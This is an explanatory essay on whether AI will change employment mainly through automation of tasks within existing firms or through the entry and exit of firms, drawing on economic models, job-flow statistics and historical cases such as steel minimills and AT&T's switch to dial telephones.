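# Will AI change employment through the rise and fall of firms or through the automation of tasks?

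## What is the difference between automating tasks and replacing firms?

Artificial intelligence (AI) can change how many people work, and in what jobs, through task substitution or firm turnover. Most research on the subject concerns task substitution, in which a machine or program takes over a task from a paid worker inside a firm that keeps operating. For example, an insurer buys software that reads claims forms and then needs fewer clerks. Firm turnover is the entry of new firms and the exit of old ones. A new insurer might use software to read claims from the start, charge less than an older company and eventually drive it out of business. Clerks lose their jobs in both cases, but when the old insurer closes, its accountants, sales staff and receptionists lose theirs too, including those whose work no program can do. The new insurer may hire some of them or none.

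The two routes overlap. The new insurer wins customers because it uses AI for work that the old one still pays people to do. That work has moved from people to software, even though neither firm replaced its own workers with AI. Separating where jobs disappear from why they disappear requires some definitions and a little arithmetic.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists who study automation usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks. A paralegal searches files, drafts letters, talks to clients and tracks deadlines, and a technology that takes over the searching leaves the rest. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed the foundational version of this idea. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) summarises their framework, in which automation has two effects on the demand for labour. The displacement effect lowers demand as machines take over tasks, and the productivity effect raises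 it because output grows and new tasks appear in which people keep an advantage. Which effect dominates depends mainly on how easily machines can replace workers. Over long periods, the new tasks matter a great deal. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) cites an estimate by David Autor and colleagues that about six in ten US workers in 2018 had a job title that was not in use in 1940.

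Esposito and Zhang also write down the choice that an employer faces over each task. A person does the task in one hour and costs the hourly wage. AI does it for the price of the computing, failed attempts included, plus a fraction v of an hour in which a person checks and corrects the result. The employer picks whichever costs less. To take made-up numbers, suppose the wage is $30 an hour and checking takes 12 minutes (v = 0.2), which costs $6. AI then gets the task if the computing costs less than $24. More efficient AI brings more tasks under that limit, and dearer computing brings fewer. If AI ends up with a share a of all the tasks that go into one unit of output, the human labour left in that unit is

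l = 1 − (1 − v) × a

When v is 0.2, automating an eighth of the tasks reduces labour per unit from 1.0 to 0.9, and automating half of them reduces it to 0.6.

Automating tasks does not necessarily reduce employment at a firm, because lower costs can bring in more business. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* measured how far AI could take over workers' tasks at individual firms between 2010 and 2023. Demand for labour fell as the average exposure of a worker's tasks rose. For a given average, demand was higher when exposure was uneven across tasks, since workers could shift their effort to the tasks that AI did not do. The overall effect on employment was small. Employment in highly exposed occupations fell relative to others, but firms that became more productive hired more people across all occupations.

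Most studies of AI and jobs start from the idea that AI automates tasks. According to a review published by Brookings, researchers usually rank occupations by AI exposure, an estimate of how likely AI is to augment or replace the work, and then compare employment trends in the more and less exposed occupations. Exposure doesn't measure use, and several clerical occupations with high exposure rank low on current AI use.

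The method cannot show from occupational data alone whether jobs were lost because firms cut staff or because firms closed. The number of bookkeepers in a country falls by a hundred whether a hundred firms each let one go or one firm that employs a hundred of them shuts. New tasks and new firms do not always appear together either. Esposito and Zhang point out that new tasks can arise inside existing firms and that new firms can employ people in familiar occupations.

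### Firms, establishments and job flows

Researchers who study turnover track employers rather than occupations, and they start by defining an employer. The Census Bureau (2026) defines an establishment as a single physical location of a business, and a firm as one or more establishments under the same owner. If a supermarket chain closes one of its shops, it loses an establishment, but the firm survives.

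For statistical purposes, a firm enters when it first has someone on its payroll and exits when it no longer has anyone. Mergers and sales complicate this. The Census Bureau's *About this Program*, which documents the yearly US statistics on business dynamics, explains that a new firm takes the age of its oldest establishment, so a company that starts by buying an existing factory does not count as newborn. The statistics also exclude self-employed people and nonemployer businesses, which have no paid employees. The United States had 30.4 million nonemployer businesses in 2023, or 78.4 percent of all establishments. A founder who works alone with AI tools is therefore not counted as an entrant until the first hire.

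Job flows are the basic measurements. Gross job creation is the number of jobs added at opening and growing workplaces over a period, and gross job destruction is the number lost at closing and shrinking ones. Creation minus destruction is the net change in jobs, the figure news reports usually give. Their sum is job reallocation. Statisticians turn each into a rate by dividing it by the average of employment at the start and end of the period.

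Even in quiet years, the numbers of jobs created and destroyed are each far larger than the net change in employment. Decker and Faberman (2025), economists at the Federal Reserve Board and the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, found that US job creation averaged 13.0 percent of employment a year from 2010 to 2019. Job destruction averaged 11.5 percent, for a net gain of 1.5 percent. At those rates, today's private sector, which has about 134 million jobs, would create some 17 million jobs and destroy 15 million every year.

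More recent figures are quarterly. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Employment Dynamics* (2026), private-sector establishments added 7.4 million jobs between December 2025 and March 2026 and lost 7.3 million, each about 5.5 percent of employment. The net gain was 88,000 jobs. Over the four quarters to March 2026, gains totaled about 30.4 million and losses about 30.1 million, but the Bureau notes that such sums do not equal the yearly flows. If a workplace cuts ten jobs in one quarter and restores them in the next, the quarterly data count both changes, but the yearly data count neither.

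Workplace openings supplied 1.5 million of the jobs gained in early 2026, and closings accounted for 1.5 million of those lost, about a fifth in each case. New firms supplied less than a fifth of the gains, because openings include new branches of old companies and seasonal businesses starting up again. Without the seasonal restarts, openings supplied 949,000 jobs, which still includes new branches. The other four-fifths of gains and losses occurred at workplaces that were open throughout, but these cannot simply be counted as task automation either, since a restaurant that loses customers to a competitor can cut staff without automating anything.

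Decker and Faberman find that 97 percent of the job reallocation beyond what the net change in jobs requires happens within narrowly defined industries, so the churn is not mainly a shift from declining industries to rising ones. Some workplaces grow while others in the same line of business shrink, and this happened at these rates before generative AI existed. A firm's closure in 2026 is therefore weak evidence about AI's effects until someone shows that closures have become more common than they would be without AI, or have hit different firms.

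### Splitting a change in employment

With output and employment figures for every firm in an industry, an exact formula can divide a change in jobs between the two routes. Let Y be a firm's output and l its labour per unit, here the number of workers per unit of output. The firm employs Y × l people, and the industry's employment is the sum of Y × l over all its firms. For a firm that survives from period 0 to period 1, the change in jobs is

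Y₁l₁ − Y₀l₀ = ½(Y₀ + Y₁)(l₁ − l₀) + ½(l₀ + l₁)(Y₁ − Y₀)

Multiplying out the right-hand side confirms this: the mixed products Y₀l₁ and Y₁l₀ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and they cancel. Adding up the survivors and then bringing in the firms that entered or left gives the change for the industry:

Change in jobs = sum over survivors of (average Y × change in l)
+ sum over survivors of (average l × change in Y)
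+ jobs at entrants
− jobs at firms that exit

Among surviving firms, the task saving is the change in labour per unit of output, l, weighted by average output. The between-firm shift is the change in their output, Y, weighted by average labour per unit. It reflects some survivors gaining business and others losing it, and it also includes any growth in the industry as a whole. The contribution of turnover is entrants' jobs minus the jobs at firms that exit.

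In a hypothetical industry, 1,000 workers make 1,000 units. Firm A adopts AI, cuts its labour per unit and gains sales. Firm B changes nothing and loses a third of its sales. Firm C closes. Firm D enters and makes 200 units with 120 workers.

| Firm | Output | Workers per unit | Jobs | Task saving | Between-firm shift | Turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 → 600 | 1.0 → 0.9 | 500 → 540 | −55 | +95 | – |
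| B | 300 → 200 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 300 → 200 | 0 | −100 | – |
| C | 200 → 0 | 1.0 → – | 200 → 0 | – | – | −200 |
| D | 0 → 200 | – → 0.6 | 0 → 120 | – | – | +120 |
| Industry | 1,000 → 1,000 | 1.0 → 0.86 | 1,000 → 860 | −55 | −5 | −80 |

Firm A's labour per unit falls by 0.1, which removes 55 jobs at its average output of 550. Its output rises by 100, which adds 95 jobs at its average labour per unit of 0.95. The industry as a whole loses 140 jobs: 55 through task saving in survivors, 5 through the between-firm shift and 80 through turnover. A dataset that followed only the survivors, A and B, would miss the 80 jobs lost through turnover.

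If the weights are firm A's starting values instead of averages, the task saving is 50 jobs, the gain from extra business is 100, and a further loss of 10 comes from both changes happening at once. Averages split that loss evenly between the two effects, so the choice of weights moves five jobs from one column to another in the four-firm example. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) applies both the three-part and the symmetric two-part versions to a related problem, the changing AI exposure of job advertisements. Its three parts are a shift of hiring between kinds of job, a redesign of the work within each kind, and an interaction of the two. The two-part version leads to much the same conclusions.

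Job-flow statistics would give a different picture of the same industry because they count only each firm's net change in employment. Firms A and D create 160 jobs between them, and firms B and C destroy 300. Firm A is the only incumbent to automate anything, but it appears only as a creator of 40 jobs, even though automation reduced its labor needs by the equivalent of 55 jobs.

Firm turnover accounts for 80 of the 140 jobs lost. All 80 were lost because firm D needs only 0.6 workers per unit. If it had needed one, as firm C did, it would have employed 200 people and turnover would have contributed nothing to the loss. Suppose D needs less labour because AI does half of its tasks, with a fifth of an hour of human checking for each, as in the earlier formula for l. Then task substitution caused the 80 job losses, even though they occurred through firm turnover and firm C never bought the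 AI.

The same table would result if D were lean for reasons unrelated to AI. D might have a better factory layout, or it might contract out its customer service to a company whose staff are on another industry's payroll. The formula cannot distinguish these causes from AI, either for D's leanness or for the fall in firm A's l.

Turnover does not have to reduce employment, either. If D's low prices had enlarged the market and D had sold 400 units with 240 workers, turnover would have added 40 jobs, and the industry would have lost only 20 overall.

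### Three readings of the question

AI could change employment through the rise and fall of firms or through the automation of tasks. Asking which it will be can be a question about accounting, causes or timing, and the answers can differ.

In accounting terms, the question is where the jobs change: in surviving firms that need less labour, in business moving between survivors, or in turnover, as firms open and close. Given the data, the formula answers this, and in the example turnover accounts for the largest share. The answer also depends on the length of the period. Firm D counts as an entrant in the year it opens. If it doubles in size the next year, a yearly count attributes the extra jobs to a surviving firm, while a ten-year count attributes all of D's jobs to entry. For this reason alone, longer periods tend to give turnover a larger share.

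On a causal reading, the question is what AI changes compared with what would have happened without it. In the example, output stayed at 1,000 units and every incumbent began with one worker per unit. If labour per unit had stayed at one, employment would have stayed at 1,000 however business moved among the firms. If AI caused the lower labour per unit at both A and D, it caused all 140 job losses, including the 80 that the accounting counts under turnover. It is therefore consistent to say that most of the change happens through turnover and that task substitution causes it.

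Conversely, the threat of a new competitor can cause an existing firm to automate. Firm A may have automated only because it expected firm D to enter the market, but the accounting would still attribute the saving to surviving firms. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models firms that choose their size and their mix of people and machines. In this model, steady improvement in AI can, under certain conditions, displace workers gradually within firms, with employment, firm size and the human share of each firm all changing smoothly. The model also allows for firms that employ no people.

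Esposito and Zhang expect savings in existing firms to come before hiring at new ones. An established software company already has a product, customers and a queue of support requests, so it can cut the human minutes per answer as soon as the AI works well enough. An entrepreneur who uses the same AI to write a new program still has to find out whether anyone wants it, make it reliable and build up a customer base, and may do all of that without hiring anyone. In their simulations, a sudden gain in AI efficiency immediately cuts paid hours by 4.6 percent. If the same gain is spread over seven years, hours dip by only a quarter of a percent and recover after about seven years. Both results depend on the assumption that existing products take time to expand when their costs fall. If they could expand instantly, automation would displace no hours overall.

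The order of events affects the job counts along the way. Suppose firms A, B and C make their changes in the first year and firm D opens in the second. After one year the industry has 740 workers and appears to have lost 260 jobs. A year later it has 860. If D opens first and C stays in business for a while, the industry has 1,060 workers early on and AI appears to be adding jobs.

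## Why would a new technology replace firms instead of changing them?

A firm that already has customers, premises and trained staff should have a head start with any new tool. In the 1990s, economists began to model when that holds, because they wanted to know whether faster technical progress raises or lowers unemployment. In *Growth and Unemployment*, Aghion and Howitt (1994) assumed that firms can bring in a new technology only by moving workers into new jobs, and that workers need time to find those jobs. Faster progress then has two opposing effects. The capitalisation effect lowers unemployment because a new job promises higher returns when the economy grows faster, so employers create more jobs. The creative destruction effect raises unemployment because each job becomes obsolete sooner and the worker has to search again.

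*Technological Progress, Job Creation and Job Destruction* (Mortensen and Pissarides, 1998) drops the assumption that the old job must end. In its model, an employer can also renovate a job by paying to update the equipment while keeping the same worker. Faster growth lowers unemployment if renovation costs less than a critical amount and raises it if renovation costs more. In an earlier version, *Technological progress* (Mortensen and Pissarides, 1995), faster growth can also increase job reallocation with no clear effect on total employment.

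### Renovate or close

The employer's choice comes down to three amounts. Let N be all the future profit from the new method, O the profit still to come from the old one, and K the cost of updating. The firm updates if

N − O > K

Otherwise it runs on the old method until that method stops making a profit, and then it closes.

A firm may close rather than adopt a new technology if updating would cost more than the profit it would add. A hypothetical firm has one worker, and its old method brings in $80,000 a year. The wage is $70,000 this year and rises by $2,000 a year because more productive employers are bidding for workers. The firm's profit therefore falls from $10,000 this year to zero in the sixth year, for a total of $30,000. A new method would bring in $90,000 a year, so profits would start at $20,000 and last ten years, for a total of $110,000. Ignoring interest, updating is worth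 the difference, $80,000. If updating costs $60,000, the firm updates and keeps the worker. If it costs $100,000, the owner makes more by keeping the old method and closing after five years. The result is the same if wages stay flat and competitors' price cuts reduce the firm's revenue by $2,000 a year, which is perhaps more likely with AI.

*The Replacement Problem in Frictional Economies* (Hornstein, Krusell and Violante, 2005) models firms that can either update their equipment or close, in an economy where equipment improves continuously and new firms can enter at any time. A firm can then wait until its old equipment earns little before it decides, and competition from entrants keeps the value of the newest equipment from rising above the cost of starting a firm. In the simplest version, which has no hiring delays, no firm closes if updating an existing job costs less than setting up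 a new firm, and no firm updates if it costs more.

In the full model, fitted to the United States, faster technological progress raised unemployment only slightly less when firms could update than when new firms had to replace them. An unemployed American found work in just over eight weeks on average and an employer filled a vacancy in about four, while a machine lasted more than 11 years. A few weeks of searching added little expense over that period, so breaking up a job cost only slightly more than keeping it. But the workers in the model are all alike. In reality, a clerk whose skills fit one insurer's systems may lose much more than eight weeks' pay when that insurer closes.

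In most of these models a firm is one worker and one machine, so a job ends exactly when the firm closes. A real insurer can cut a hundred jobs, hire fifty different people and survive. Tanaka's *Embodied technological progress, heterogeneous multiworker firms, and unemployment* allows firms to have many workers. Some firms keep up with technology and hire, while others become obsolete and shrink. In the simulation, changes in the mix of these two kinds of firm explained almost all the variation in unemployment.

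### Why updating costs an existing firm more

Suppose the new method costs $100,000 for everyone and brings in profits of $110,000. An entrant would adopt it. An existing firm that expects $30,000 from the old method would not, because switching would raise its profits by only $80,000. Kenneth Arrow described this in 1962, and economists call it the replacement effect because the new profits partly replace profits the firm already has. The effect is strongest when the old profits are safe. If a competitor is about to take the $30,000 anyway, and switching would keep the customers, then switching is worth the full $110,000 to the existing firm too.

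The cost K can also be higher for an older firm. In 1990 Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark coined the term "architectural innovation" for a change in how a product's parts fit together that leaves the parts mostly unchanged. They studied makers of the machines that print circuits on silicon chips, where established firms kept losing their lead to newcomers. A firm organizes its departments, and the communication between them, around its existing product. Because its engineers know each part well, they tend to underrate changes in how the parts connect.

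*From Augmentation to Reconstruction* (2026) describes a stage of adoption in which firms delegate many tasks to AI but keep the forms, queues, approvals and meetings they designed for people. An insurer at this stage might use software to read a claim in seconds, then leave it waiting three days for a supervisor's signature.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2021), in *AI Adoption and System-Wide Change*, worked out when a mismatch between a firm's decisions cancels the gains from AI. Their example is a retailer that decides what to recommend and what to stock. Without AI, it stocks its most popular product and recommends it to everyone. AI lets it fit the recommendations to each customer, but the stock manager doesn't see them and keeps ordering the popular product. In a modular firm, each decision earns something even if the other goes wrong. Amazon is roughly like this, since ordering is so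 convenient that shoppers will often take a second-best item that is in stock. Both decisions have to be right in a tightly linked firm such as StitchFix, which picks clothes for customers, sends them out and earns nothing from a garment that comes back.

To put made-up numbers on the model, suppose the popular product suits 60 percent of customers. In the modular firm, a right recommendation earns $5 and matching stock earns $3. In the linked firm, getting both right earns $10 and anything less earns nothing. Average earnings per customer are then:

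| Firm | No AI | AI, stocking unchanged | AI, stocking follows the recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular | $6.00 | $6.80 | $8.00 |
| Tightly linked | $6.00 | $6.00 | $10.00 |

The linked firm gains nothing from AI until it reorganises its stocking, and then it gains twice as much as the modular firm. The model has no entrants, and an existing firm that reorganises earns the same $10 a new firm would. New firms would replace existing ones only if having old routines to undo made reorganising harder, as Henderson and Clark's work gives some reason to expect.

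### Substitution between whole systems

Timothy Bresnahan, an economist at Stanford whose work on modularity prompted that model, doubts that tasks are the right unit of analysis. According to *Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Aggregate Growth Prospects* (2021), the AI then in large-scale use brought in hundreds of billions of dollars without replacing human work task by task. It consisted of user interfaces and engines that match consumers with products. Nobody had paid staff to choose products individually for several million shoppers, so recommendation engines didn't take over anyone's task. Instead, whole systems of production replaced older ones, at least as much because of the qualities of what they offered as because of lower costs.

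Shop assistants can therefore lose their jobs to an online store even if AI does none of the tasks they did. A study that scores those tasks for AI exposure would miss this loss. But a new system does not always mean a new firm, because a chain of shops can build its own online store.

The first half of the argument no longer holds, because language models draft letters, write code and answer customers, all of which firms pay people to do. At an August 2024 panel, transcribed in the Technology Policy Institute's *The Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Carol Corrado of the Conference Board, a business research organisation, described companies that load their product manuals into a language model. The model answers customers' questions after a sale and hands over to a human expert when it finds no answer. That half of the argument was probably too strong even for older AI,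 since *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* found falling demand for labour in exposed tasks from 2010 onwards.

The second half, about systems, has held up better. At the same panel, Bresnahan observed that AI was first used where mistakes did little harm, since a shopper can ignore a bad recommendation. Where mistakes could do more harm, a firm has to invent a way of working that catches them. In *What innovation paths for AI to become a GPT?*, Bresnahan (2024) likewise argues that AI needs further inventions before it can become a general-purpose technology (GPT) across many industries. More reliable agents need less checking, but someone still has to decide where in the process to check their work.

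*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) shows how automating tasks can change a whole system of production. It treats production as a sequence of steps. A data scientist, for instance, defines a question, finds the data, analyses them, drafts a report and presents it. If AI does the middle three steps as a chain, a person checks only the report, so checking takes the same effort for three steps as for one.

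Suppose each of those three steps takes a person 15 minutes, a check takes 20 minutes, and AI gets each step right 75 percent of the time. Handing over one step never saves time, because one check takes longer than the step. If AI does all three steps, it gets them all right on 42 percent of attempts. A good report takes an average of 2.4 attempts and 47 minutes of checking, compared with 45 minutes by hand, so the person keeps all three steps. If AI's reliability rises to 80 percent, average checking time falls to 39 minutes and the person hands over all three steps at once.

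Improvements in AI may therefore change little for a long time and then cause an abrupt reorganisation. To test the idea, Demirer and colleagues combined lists of the tasks in each US occupation with data on what people use Anthropic's AI for. The steps that AI did tended to be consecutive. Among occupations with the same share of steps exposed to AI, those whose exposed steps were scattered across the workflow used AI for fewer of them. However, a language model supplied the order of the steps, so the test depends on how closely that order matches the way people work.

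If one department finds the data and another analyses them, the boundary between their jobs runs through the middle of the chain of tasks. An existing firm has to redraw that boundary, while a new firm doesn't have one to redraw. In the model, any firm can redraw it in the long run.

### Early losses in American factories

In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) were able to measure whether older firms do find the change harder. They helped the Census Bureau write questions about AI for a compulsory survey of factories and analysed about 28,500 of them in 2021. They estimate that 23 percent of US factories used some AI, for example to inspect products or predict when equipment would need maintenance. A second dataset covers about 55,000 manufacturing firms in 2012 and 2017, with their growth to 2021. Both datasets predate the current language models.

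Factories that used one standard deviation more AI produced 1.3 percent less from the same inputs. Within the same firm over time, the loss was around 2 percent. Well-run factories might adopt AI sooner, which would hide some of the loss, so the researchers also compared factories whose managers did and did not report a lack of AI expertise as an obstacle. The estimated loss was then 44 percent, with a margin of error from roughly 13 to 65 percent. This estimate applies only to factories whose decision to adopt AI depended on expertise, about 3 percent of the sample, and they had digitised less of their information than most. It also assumes that AI expertise affects output only through AI, and it is best read as a sign of how badly adoption can go. The smaller estimates are a better guide to the typical adopter.

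By the same method, adopting AI reduced productivity by about two-thirds at factories more than 25 years old but had no clear effect at younger ones. The estimates for firms imply that AI raised productivity at those younger than about 13 years and lowered it at older ones. About half of the loss at old factories came from dropping management routines that had worked, such as reviewing performance figures with shop-floor staff and making sure everyone knew the production targets. Factories that adopted AI also accumulated more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff.

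The losses were temporary, at least for the firms that survived. From 2017 to 2021, employment grew by 0.8 percentage points more at firms with one standard deviation more AI use, while employment across manufacturing fell by 1.5 percent. Sales and productivity also grew faster at firms that used more AI, though the difference was smaller at older firms.

McElheran and colleagues conclude that industrial AI does not favour incumbents and may encourage creative destruction. Their results show that K includes the price of the technology, lost output and lost know-how, and that older firms lose more output and know-how. The results do not show that older firms close as a result. The firm data are a balanced panel, so they exclude firms that shut before 2017 or opened after 2012. One finding suggests an advantage for large incumbents, since output per worker was about 40 percent higher at a company's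 other factories when some of its factories adopted AI.

### The case for incumbents

The firms that had gained most from AI by 2024 were mostly large and successful before they used it. Bresnahan told the Technology Policy Institute panel that the deepest uses were in a couple of dozen companies, including Meta and Alphabet. About 6 percent of American companies had an AI application that management knew about, and they too had generally digitised their work beforehand. Larger firms also adopt AI earlier in almost every country studied. Training a system costs much the same whether it serves a thousand customers or a million, which favours firms with more customers.

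Data may protect incumbents better than technology does. Corrado argued that a rival can copy an AI technique almost for free but has to collect the data behind it again. Lyft could imitate Uber because both could use public transport data, and financial start-ups attract more investment in countries that make banks share customer information. A new insurer might have excellent software but no record of which past claims turned out to be fraudulent. It would also need a licence, enough capital to satisfy the regulator and brokers willing to sell its policies. In the one-worker example, suppose meeting these needs adds $50,000 to the new method's $100,000 cost. An entrant would then pay $150,000 for profits of $110,000, so nobody would enter.

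Updating may also be getting cheaper. A firm no longer needs to build its own AI, because it can subscribe to a model or wait for AI to appear in the business software it already uses. Bresnahan compared this to the graphical interface, which let people without technical training use a personal computer. If a subscription cuts the cost of updating from $100,000 to $70,000, the existing firm in the example updates after all.

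The argument that cheap AI helps old firms update is strong where AI does a separable piece of work. It is weaker where the gain depends on reorganising everything around that piece, since buying a subscription doesn't change where in the process a supervisor signs off or what the stock manager orders. New firms can buy the same subscription, but the cost of getting a licence, data and first customers keeps them out.

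### When each route should dominate

In the one-worker example, the existing firm updates if updating costs less than $80,000, and a new firm enters if starting up costs less than $110,000.

| | Starting a firm costs less than $110,000 | Starting a firm costs more than $110,000 |
|---|---|---|
| **Updating costs less than $80,000** | Old firms automate and new ones compete with them | Old firms automate and few new ones open |
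| **Updating costs more than $80,000** | New firms open and old ones eventually close | Old methods carry on until they stop paying |

Automation inside existing firms should dominate where AI does tasks that can be separated from the rest of the work, suppliers add it to software that firms already have, and customers are hard to win without a licence or private data. Insurance and banking seem to fit. Firm turnover should dominate where most of the gain comes from reorganising the work and a newcomer can reach customers cheaply, as in much of online retail and software. Safe profits at the old firms make turnover even more likely, because they give owners a reason to put off reorganising.

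An industry can also shift from changing its firms to replacing them as AI improves. While AI is reliable only at single tasks, an incumbent can buy it without reorganising. Once AI can carry out a long chain of steps, most of the gain goes to firms that have organised their work around that chain. Updating then becomes much more expensive for an incumbent, but hardly more expensive for an entrant.

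## What happened in earlier waves of technology?

Nobody can yet say which route AI will take, but some older technologies have been in use long enough for their effects to be seen. In American steelmaking and retailing, most productivity growth came from better plants and shops taking business from worse ones or replacing them. In the telephone industry, by contrast, one company automated its own exchanges over six decades and dominated the business throughout.

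### Steel mills that could not switch

Integrated production, the traditional way to make steel, smelts iron ore with coke in a blast furnace, then turns the iron into steel in a second furnace. A minimill skips the first stage and melts scrap in an electric furnace, so it can operate profitably at a much smaller size. Collard-Wexler and De Loecker (2013), in *Reallocation and Technology*, followed American steel plants through Census Bureau records from 1963 to 2002 and found that none switched from one method to the other. In terms of the renovate-or-close models, updating an integrated plant cost too much for anyone to try.

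Employment in the industry fell from about 500,000 in 1960 to 100,000 in 2000, while production fell only from 130 million to 110 million tons. Output per worker rose from 260 to 1,100 tons a year. If the whole industry is treated as a single firm, the earlier formula for splitting a change in jobs attributes about 352,000 of the 400,000 lost jobs to falling labour per ton and 48,000 to falling output.

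It is harder to say how many of those 352,000 jobs disappeared through turnover, because the study breaks down productivity growth, not job losses. It measures total factor productivity, the output a plant gets from a given amount of labour, materials and capital. This rose by 22 percent over the four decades. Improvements inside plants that stayed open accounted for 9.5 percentage points, or 43 percent of the growth. The other 57 percent came from output moving between plants and from plants opening and closing, although the study's text puts this share at two-thirds.

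At first, minimills could make only cheaper products, such as the bars that reinforce concrete, so they competed with only part of the steel industry. Their share of hot-rolled bar rose from 24 percent in 1977 to 81 percent in 2002, but as late as 1997 they made only about 15 percent of sheet steel. Integrated plants that made bars tended to close, while those that specialised in sheet were much more likely to survive. By 2002 the average integrated plant had caught up with the average minimill in productivity, largely because the less productive integrated plants had closed.

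In 1963 integrated steel plants shipped 23 percent more per worker, by value, than minimills did, and the gap closed only gradually. The minimills therefore did not win by employing fewer people per dollar of sales, as the entrant did in the four-firm example, where this caused all the turnover losses. Bars sell for less than sheet, so a comparison by the ton might look different. Minimills had the advantage when capital and materials are counted too. Much of the labour saving in steel may have come from competition that closed the least efficient old plants and moved their business to better ones.

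Collard-Wexler and De Loecker estimate that competition from imports could explain at most a third of the productivity growth in steel. Imports also gained ground more slowly in steel than in the rest of manufacturing. Union membership fell at the same rate in steel as in manufacturing as a whole, so its decline cannot easily explain why steel did so much better.

Steel plants could also open and close without any firm counting as an entrant or an exit. About 9 percent of firms owned both integrated plants and minimills, and these firms made 43 percent of the industry's output. Such a firm could close an integrated plant and open a minimill.

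### New shops and old chains

The difference between firms and establishments matters even more in retailing. In *Market Selection, Reallocation, and Restructuring in the U.S. Retail Trade Sector*, Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2006) used data on individual shops to study the 1990s, when the industry reorganised and adopted new technology. Virtually all the growth in labour productivity came from new shops displacing much less productive ones that closed.

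As with firms C and D in the four-firm example, this kind of replacement reduces employment unless lower prices bring in enough extra sales. Productivity growth alone therefore cannot show whether retailing lost jobs.

Many new shops belonged to existing firms. National chains opened many of the most productive ones, while many of the least productive shops that closed were their owner's only shop. When an independent grocer closes after a chain opens a branch nearby, the jobs lost at the grocer count as firm turnover, but the jobs added at the branch count as a between-firm shift because the chain already existed. If establishments are counted instead of firms, both the lost and the added jobs count as turnover.

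The study also measures the effects of restructuring and technology together. Chains had scanners and computerised stock control, but they also had larger shops, more buying power and different locations. The retail case is good evidence that productivity can rise almost entirely because new workplaces replace old ones, but it is weaker evidence of how much of that replacement was due to technology.

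### The telephone operators

Around 1920, American Telephone and Telegraph (AT&T) was the largest employer in the United States, and operators made up about half its workforce. Most were young women who connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Mechanical switching let callers make the connection themselves by turning a dial. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) uses the staggered spread of the dial to measure what happened to the operators and to the young women who might have become operators later.

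"Answering the Call of Automation" compares 261 smaller cities that switched from telephone operators to dial service by 1940 with about 2,600 similar-sized cities that did not, using census records from 1910 to 1940. Local companies within the AT&T system made their own decisions, so similar places often switched at very different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial service in 1924, but Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, waited until 1939. After a city switched, the number of young women working as operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 percent. Their jobs had made up about 2 percent of employment among young, white, American-born women.

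No firm had to close for this to happen, and few technologies have removed one occupation so abruptly.

The operators themselves fared worse than the next generation. Women are hard to follow from one census to the next because they usually changed their names on marriage, so the researchers used family trees that descendants had compiled online. They traced about 27,000 operators over a decade and compared them with working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhoods. Operators in cities that changed over were 8 percentage points less likely to be operators ten years later, a drop of about a third from the usual rate. Those over 25 were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Among the women who kept working, a changeover raised the chance of moving to a lower-paying occupation by about 10 points.

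Young women who reached working age after the changeover were as likely to have jobs as before. More of them became typists and secretaries, and others worked in restaurants. Much of the growth in secretarial work was in local industries that had not employed secretaries before, which suggests employers found new uses for workers the telephone company no longer hired. The recovery was weaker in manufacturing cities and during the Great Depression. Wage records from the period are sparse, but they do not show a significant fall in local pay.

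### Why the telephone company survived

AT&T was slow to automate telephone switching. An inventor had devised mechanical switching by 1889, but the company installed its first dial telephones in 1919 and converted its last manual exchange in 1978. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) attribute the delay partly to how many parts of the business switching affected. Replacing the operators also meant changing equipment, prices, billing and customer service. The changeover in a city took only a few minutes, but preparing for it took two or three years. The company had to obtain regulators' approval, give every subscriber a new telephone, and draw up new numbers and directories.

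The gain also depended on the size of the exchange. An exchange with N subscribers has N(N − 1)/2 possible connections, or about half a million for 1,000 subscribers and 50 million for 10,000. As a network grew, more calls had to pass through more than one operator. Machines paid for themselves first in large cities, and in small towns only after equipment became cheaper or the number of subscribers grew.

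New firms did not displace AT&T, although a handful used mechanical switching before it did. Thousands of independent telephone companies entered the industry after the original patents expired in 1894, and by the early 1900s they served about half of all telephones. But AT&T bought independents across the country, and its share was back to 79 percent by the early 1930s. It was usually the only provider in cities.

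Feigenbaum and Gross do not think monopoly caused the delay. Regulators limited AT&T's return on capital, which gave it a reason to invest in expensive equipment, and its size let it spread the fixed costs. But monopoly probably helps explain why the delay did AT&T so little damage. In most cities, callers who wanted a dial had no other company to switch to, and a new company would have had to connect its subscribers to everyone else's. Updating was expensive, but entering the market was even harder, so the old method lasted until AT&T was ready to replace it.

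### New firms in the computing era

The spread of computers provides a broader test because it affected almost every industry. Esposito and Zhang divided American employers into those operating before 1978 and those that entered in 1978 or later. By 1998 the later entrants had 45.7 million workers, or 42.4 percent of the total, while jobs at the older group had fallen by 5.7 million. The entrants spanned many industries, not just technology. In a similar comparison of 84 industries, firms that entered from 1977 on held more than a quarter of employment in 66.

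Five years after they started, the new firms from a typical year together still had about 80 percent as many jobs as they began with. That figure combines firms that grew with firms that shrank or closed, so it does not mean that 80 percent of the firms survived or that 80 percent of the workers stayed.

These numbers support turnover less strongly than they seem to, because they partly reflect how net job creation is calculated. A new firm starts with no employees, so in its first year it can only add jobs. Existing firms can add or lose jobs, and their total includes the jobs lost when firms close. Between 1982 and 1998, firms in their first year added an average of 2.8 million jobs a year, while existing firms lost a net average of about 1 million. New firms usually supply most or all net job creation, whether or not a major technology is spreading.

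Economic growth adds to the effect. Esposito and Zhang's figures imply that total employment rose from about 70 million to 108 million over the twenty years. If the firms already operating before 1978 had kept exactly the same number of jobs, later entrants would still have held 37 percent of employment in 1998, because all the additional jobs would have been theirs. The older firms' actual losses account for only about 5 points of the 42 percent. The 42 percent also includes entrants that didn't use new technology, such as a restaurant that opened in 1985 and never bought a computer.

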